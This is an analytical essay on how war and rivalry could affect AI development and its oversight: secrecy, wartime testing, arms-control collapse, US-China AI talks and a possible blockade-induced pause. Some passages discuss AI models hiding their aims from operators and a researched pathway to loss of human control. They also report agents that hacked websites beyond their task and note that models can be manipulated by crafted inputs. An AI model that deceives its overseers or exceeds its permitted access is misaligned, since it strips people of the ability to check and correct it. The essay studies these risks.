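Espionage lets a government copy a rival's methods or learn how close the rival is to a breakthrough. Sabotage can damage a specific data centre or power line, whereas a proxy war mostly damages the country where it takes place. Russia's agencies already use sabotage in Europe. *World War III May Already Have Started—in the Shadows* (Tuccille, 2024) lists arson in London and arrests in Germany over alleged plots against American military sites. These attacks relate to the war in Ukraine, but the same methods could be used against a data centre. No government has publicly proposed anything like a proxy war, though some analysts have proposed deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage.

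Timing is another reason a government would be unlikely to start a proxy war to slow a rival's AI development. The Soviet Union spent more than nine years in Afghanistan, while the leading American and Chinese AI laboratories are months apart. A government that expected its rival to build superintelligence next year would need something faster than a proxy war, and one that expected it in 20 years could rely on export controls and its own research.

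An intelligence agency is more likely to prolong an existing war than to start one, because the local fighters need no persuading and the agency only has to keep sending weapons or money. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the EU's top diplomat in July 2025 that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. If that report is right, Beijing already sees a benefit in keeping a rival busy elsewhere. Any help this distraction gave Chinese AI would probably be a side effect.

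## How war weakens the institutions that manage AI

War could make AI more dangerous by damaging the institutions that check what laboratories build, even if it damaged no chip factories. Most of these institutions are only a few years old. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government bodies to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. International summits on AI began the same month at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China signed the same declaration. Laboratories have their own safety teams, and some let outside evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, examine models before release. Scientists from many countries write a joint International AI Safety Report, and American and Chinese officials have begun regular talks. Much of this depends on promises that a company or government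 could drop without breaking any law.

### Secrecy and haste

Outside reviewers cannot check research that is kept secret. From 1940 American physicists held back their papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The secrecy kept other scientists from examining the work and also alerted a rival to the project.

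AI laboratories still publish the results of many safety tests, and anyone can look for flaws in a public model. A model built for war would be classified. Evaluators would need security clearances, foreign evaluators would probably lose access, and university researchers could not study the model.

Safety teams inside a secret project could still warn their superiors, but nobody else. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons much harder. The government kept their report secret until the following year.

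Wartime haste can also spread a flaw widely. In 1942 the US Army vaccinated its soldiers against yellow fever, which it expected them to encounter in the tropics. The makers had stabilised the vaccine with human blood serum, although doctors in Brazil had already seen jaundice after similar injections. Some batches carried hepatitis B, and about 50,000 soldiers fell ill. A flaw in an AI model could spread the same way, because every unit using the model would have it.

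Armies often test their weapons more realistically in war than in peace, and a drone that misses its target gets a software update within weeks. But these tests show only whether a system does its job. They would not reveal a model that performs well while hiding what it is doing from its operators. Checking for that takes time and specialists that a government at war may want to use elsewhere.

Government testing bodies would probably survive a war better than outside evaluators, because officials would want to know what their own models and captured ones could do. Government tests would probably concentrate on hacking and weapons. Britain moved in this direction in peacetime, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

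Courts and legislatures are the last check on a government that misuses its emergency powers. Judges find it hard to question a claim of military necessity when the evidence is secret. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast after government lawyers withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's case. But wartime checks don't always fail. In July 2025, under martial law, Ukraine's parliament passed a law in a single day that ended the independence of two anti-corruption agencies. It reversed the decision nine days later, after thousands of people protested and the European Union objected.

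### From war to loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues, who modelled how smaller wars could grow into great-power wars, also asked whether smaller wars could cause people to lose control of AI. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and describe three pathways without giving numbers, which they think would be falsely precise.

A government at war that is short of time and resources may put AI into its command, logistics or intelligence systems before anyone has checked whether the AI's goals match what its operators intend. This argument depends on two assumptions that could be wrong: that careful checking makes a system slower or less capable, and that leaders fear losing the war more than they fear an AI acting against their intentions. Mistakes at the front kill people, so commanders may prefer a reliable system to a more capable one, and researchers may find ways to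 make AI safe without reducing its performance much.

War may also lead people to give AI wider powers. Long wars wear down ministries and headquarters, and a government without enough trained officials may let AI do their work. A system with hidden aims would then have more information, control more of what happens and act for longer without supervision. The effect would be smaller, or might reverse, if AI helped officials instead of replacing them and they could still step in.

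War may also make AI failures harder to detect and stop. Many AI systems from different makers would be acting alongside people and against an enemy's systems. If a supply network failed, investigators might not know whether the cause was a bug, an enemy attack or an AI system pursuing its own aims. Leaders who thought early use of AI would decide the war might also be too committed to withdraw it. Kempkey and colleagues consider this the least certain of their mechanisms, partly because AI could also help people monitor other AI systems.

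Like the escalation models, these pathways assume that highly capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups. In a war between the United States and China, both sides would have it from the start, so the argument may be stronger for great-power wars than for the wars it was written about. But Kempkey and colleagues are not sure that war adds much to the pressure of ordinary competition. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, even though its researchers were not under wartime pressure.

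Jamming pushed both armies in Ukraine towards autonomous drones, which is good evidence that war leads people to hand decisions to machines. It doesn't support the part of the argument about hidden aims, because a small program that recognises tanks has none.

Handing decisions over to AI would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed. They think a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear decisions too. They also note that people can manipulate today's frontier models with carefully worded inputs, which an enemy would have strong reason to try.

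### What the war in Ukraine did to treaties and science

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western help for Ukraine, though he promised to stay within the limits.

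New START could be extended only once, and the two governments had already done so. The United States broke off the talks that might have produced a replacement a day after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says this left Washington and Moscow without any arms-control treaty, informal understanding or negotiation for the first time since the 1970s. However, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war remain, including one from 1971, but they do not limit arsenals.

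The war is only one reason arms control between the United States and Russia has weakened. The United States had left two other treaties with Russia before 2022, one of them because Russia had broken it. Kommersant reports that Washington ignored Putin's offer to keep New START's limits temporarily because it did not want to restrict itself as China built up its forces. The war ended the inspections and the talks, and competition with China then gave Washington a reason not to revive them.

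Talks between the United States and Russia on cybercrime may be a guide to what would happen to talks on AI. After Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, their officials began confidential talks about criminal hackers. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had attacked American companies. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and by April, according to a Russian official, Washington had closed the channel. The talks ended even though they had been useful to both governments and the United States was not fighting in the war.

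The invasion also disrupted scientific cooperation. German research organisations froze their joint projects with Russia within days. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1960s, but in November 2024 it ended its cooperation with Russia and excluded about 500 researchers. It kept its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, over Ukraine's objections. Cooperation on the International Space Station also survived. Americans and Russians still fly on each other's spacecraft, and neither country could easily keep the station going alone. American and Chinese AI laboratories have no comparable joint project, and their research has far more military value than particle physics.

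The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were already slow, because the group in Geneva that holds them can act only by consensus. Two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped the group from adopting its agenda, so the delegates could meet only informally. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted to continue the discussions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar text. The American vote had more to do with the Trump administration's dislike of international rules than with Ukraine.

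Those abstentions suggest that countries under threat don't want to give up a weapon they may need. The same thing has happened with landmines. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 all five announced they were leaving because of the danger from Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. If AI-guided drones save a country from invasion, it will be very hard to persuade that country's neighbours to ban them.

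The war has also made some governments more hostile to international courts. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders pledged in a declaration at Shenzhen in November 2026 to uphold state officials' immunity in such courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also agreed to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

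### US-China talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they did not meet regularly until 2026. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

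The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Washington later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The American statements call the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean AI that far surpasses people.

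On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most useful result so far, because each government could learn how to find dangerous abilities without revealing how its own companies build models. The next session was due on 27 November.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives an example of how the incident channel could be used. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere, Washington would need a quick way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the two governments have not said what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. The channel would be least useful in a war,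 when neither side would have much reason to believe the other's explanation.

The agreement on military AI is looser still. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in major military decisions, but no written statement includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account says only that AI should remain under human control and does not mention military systems. It's unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to understand and covers the most dangerous case.

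Technology disputes continued alongside the talks. The American restrictions on remote access to chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department helped write the restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. If Chan is right, a war that ended that lead would make an American president less willing to talk. He considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

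A collapse of the trade truce could end the AI talks, which are part of the trade negotiations. A dispute over Taiwan could also end them, even if it never came close to war. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on other subjects, including climate. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November. In July 2024 China stopped its nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing may stop the AI talks too if Trump approves the $14 billion arms package for the island.

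### Institutions that came out of wars and crises

Wars and near-wars have also led to new institutions, and some people hope that a serious scare would do the same for AI. The table lists the cases they cite most often.

| Institution | What led to it | How long it took | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The Second World War | Charter signed seven weeks after Germany surrendered | Control of atomic weapons |
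| Washington–Moscow hotline | The Cuban missile crisis | Eight months | Any limit on weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The Cuban missile crisis, after years of talks | Ten months | Underground nuclear tests |
| Smallpox eradication | A Soviet proposal in 1958 | Over 20 years | Secret work on smallpox as a weapon |

The Allies drafted the plan for the United Nations in 1944, while they still needed one another to win the war. In June 1946, after the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or supervise all dangerous nuclear work and punish anyone who broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would go first, another case of the commitment problem. The Americans tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during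 the negotiations, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

This failure is the closest parallel to an attempt to limit frontier AI after a war. One country was ahead in a technology with enormous military value, and an agreement would have required it to give up that lead. The two great powers failed to agree even though they had just won a war together.

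The agreements of 1963 required much less. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline, a teleprinter link, solved that problem with almost no sacrifice by either side. American and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. They settled on a treaty that allowed underground tests and banned those in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the other's territory. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. China, which did not sign, exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

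The campaign against smallpox shows that cooperation between rival powers can survive proxy wars. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Organization in 1958. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensive phase from 1967, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the American and Soviet governments backed opposite sides in Vietnam. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The cooperation did not stop the Soviet military programme, in which scientists were secretly producing smallpox as a weapon.

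These agreements succeeded where neither superpower had to give up an advantage and each could check what it needed to without trusting the other. In 1963 the diplomats also had drafts ready, and the two countries had not fought each other. A crisis over Taiwan that ended peacefully might lead to similar measures for AI, such as a working incident channel, shared testing methods or a written rule about nuclear decisions. A limit on training powerful models would be harder to achieve, because inspectors would need to know what is happening inside data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help monitor such agreements, but both governments would first have to trust the AI.

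A war between the United States and China would make it much harder for them to cooperate on AI. After their troops fought in Korea, the two governments had no diplomatic relations until 1979, and their scientists had little contact for two decades. If a war over Taiwan had the same effect, the countries with the strongest AI laboratories might not discuss AI again until long after the technology had matured.

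### Whether a wartime pause would help

If a blockade of Taiwan delayed AI, safety researchers could in principle use the time to catch up. How much they gained would depend mainly on whether they kept their share of the chips.

Suppose a laboratory gives its safety researchers a tenth of its compute, and a two-year blockade holds its total compute to about 1.5 times the starting amount, as in the earlier example of a 90 per cent cutoff. In peacetime the laboratory would have reached that level in about five and a half months, and its safety researchers would by then have used as much compute as the whole pre-war laboratory uses in three weeks. Over the two years of the cutoff they would use about twelve weeks' worth. The safety researchers would therefore have about four times as much compute and working time before the laboratory reached the same size.

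That advantage disappears if safety researchers' share of the compute falls by about three-quarters, from a tenth to roughly 2.5 per cent. A cut that large is plausible in a war. A laboratory short of chips would have military customers to serve and a rival to worry about, and its safety team would be the easiest group to take chips from. The researchers would still have more time to think, but much safety research consists of experiments on large models, which need a lot of compute.

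The example also leaves out software progress, which would continue to improve models during the cutoff, so safety researchers would need to keep more than a quarter of their old share to break even.

Computing power would not be enough to make AI safe without working institutions. If a safety team found a serious flaw in a model during a war, secrecy rules might stop it from telling other laboratories, and the enemy's laboratories would not hear of it. A government that believed it was losing could also use the model despite the flaw.

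People who want to slow AI development have little reason to welcome a war that would slow it. If governments negotiated a pause, they could agree on how to use the time and check each other's compliance. A blockade of Taiwan would impose a pause without any such agreement, and whoever got chips first when it ended would have a strong incentive to make up for lost time.
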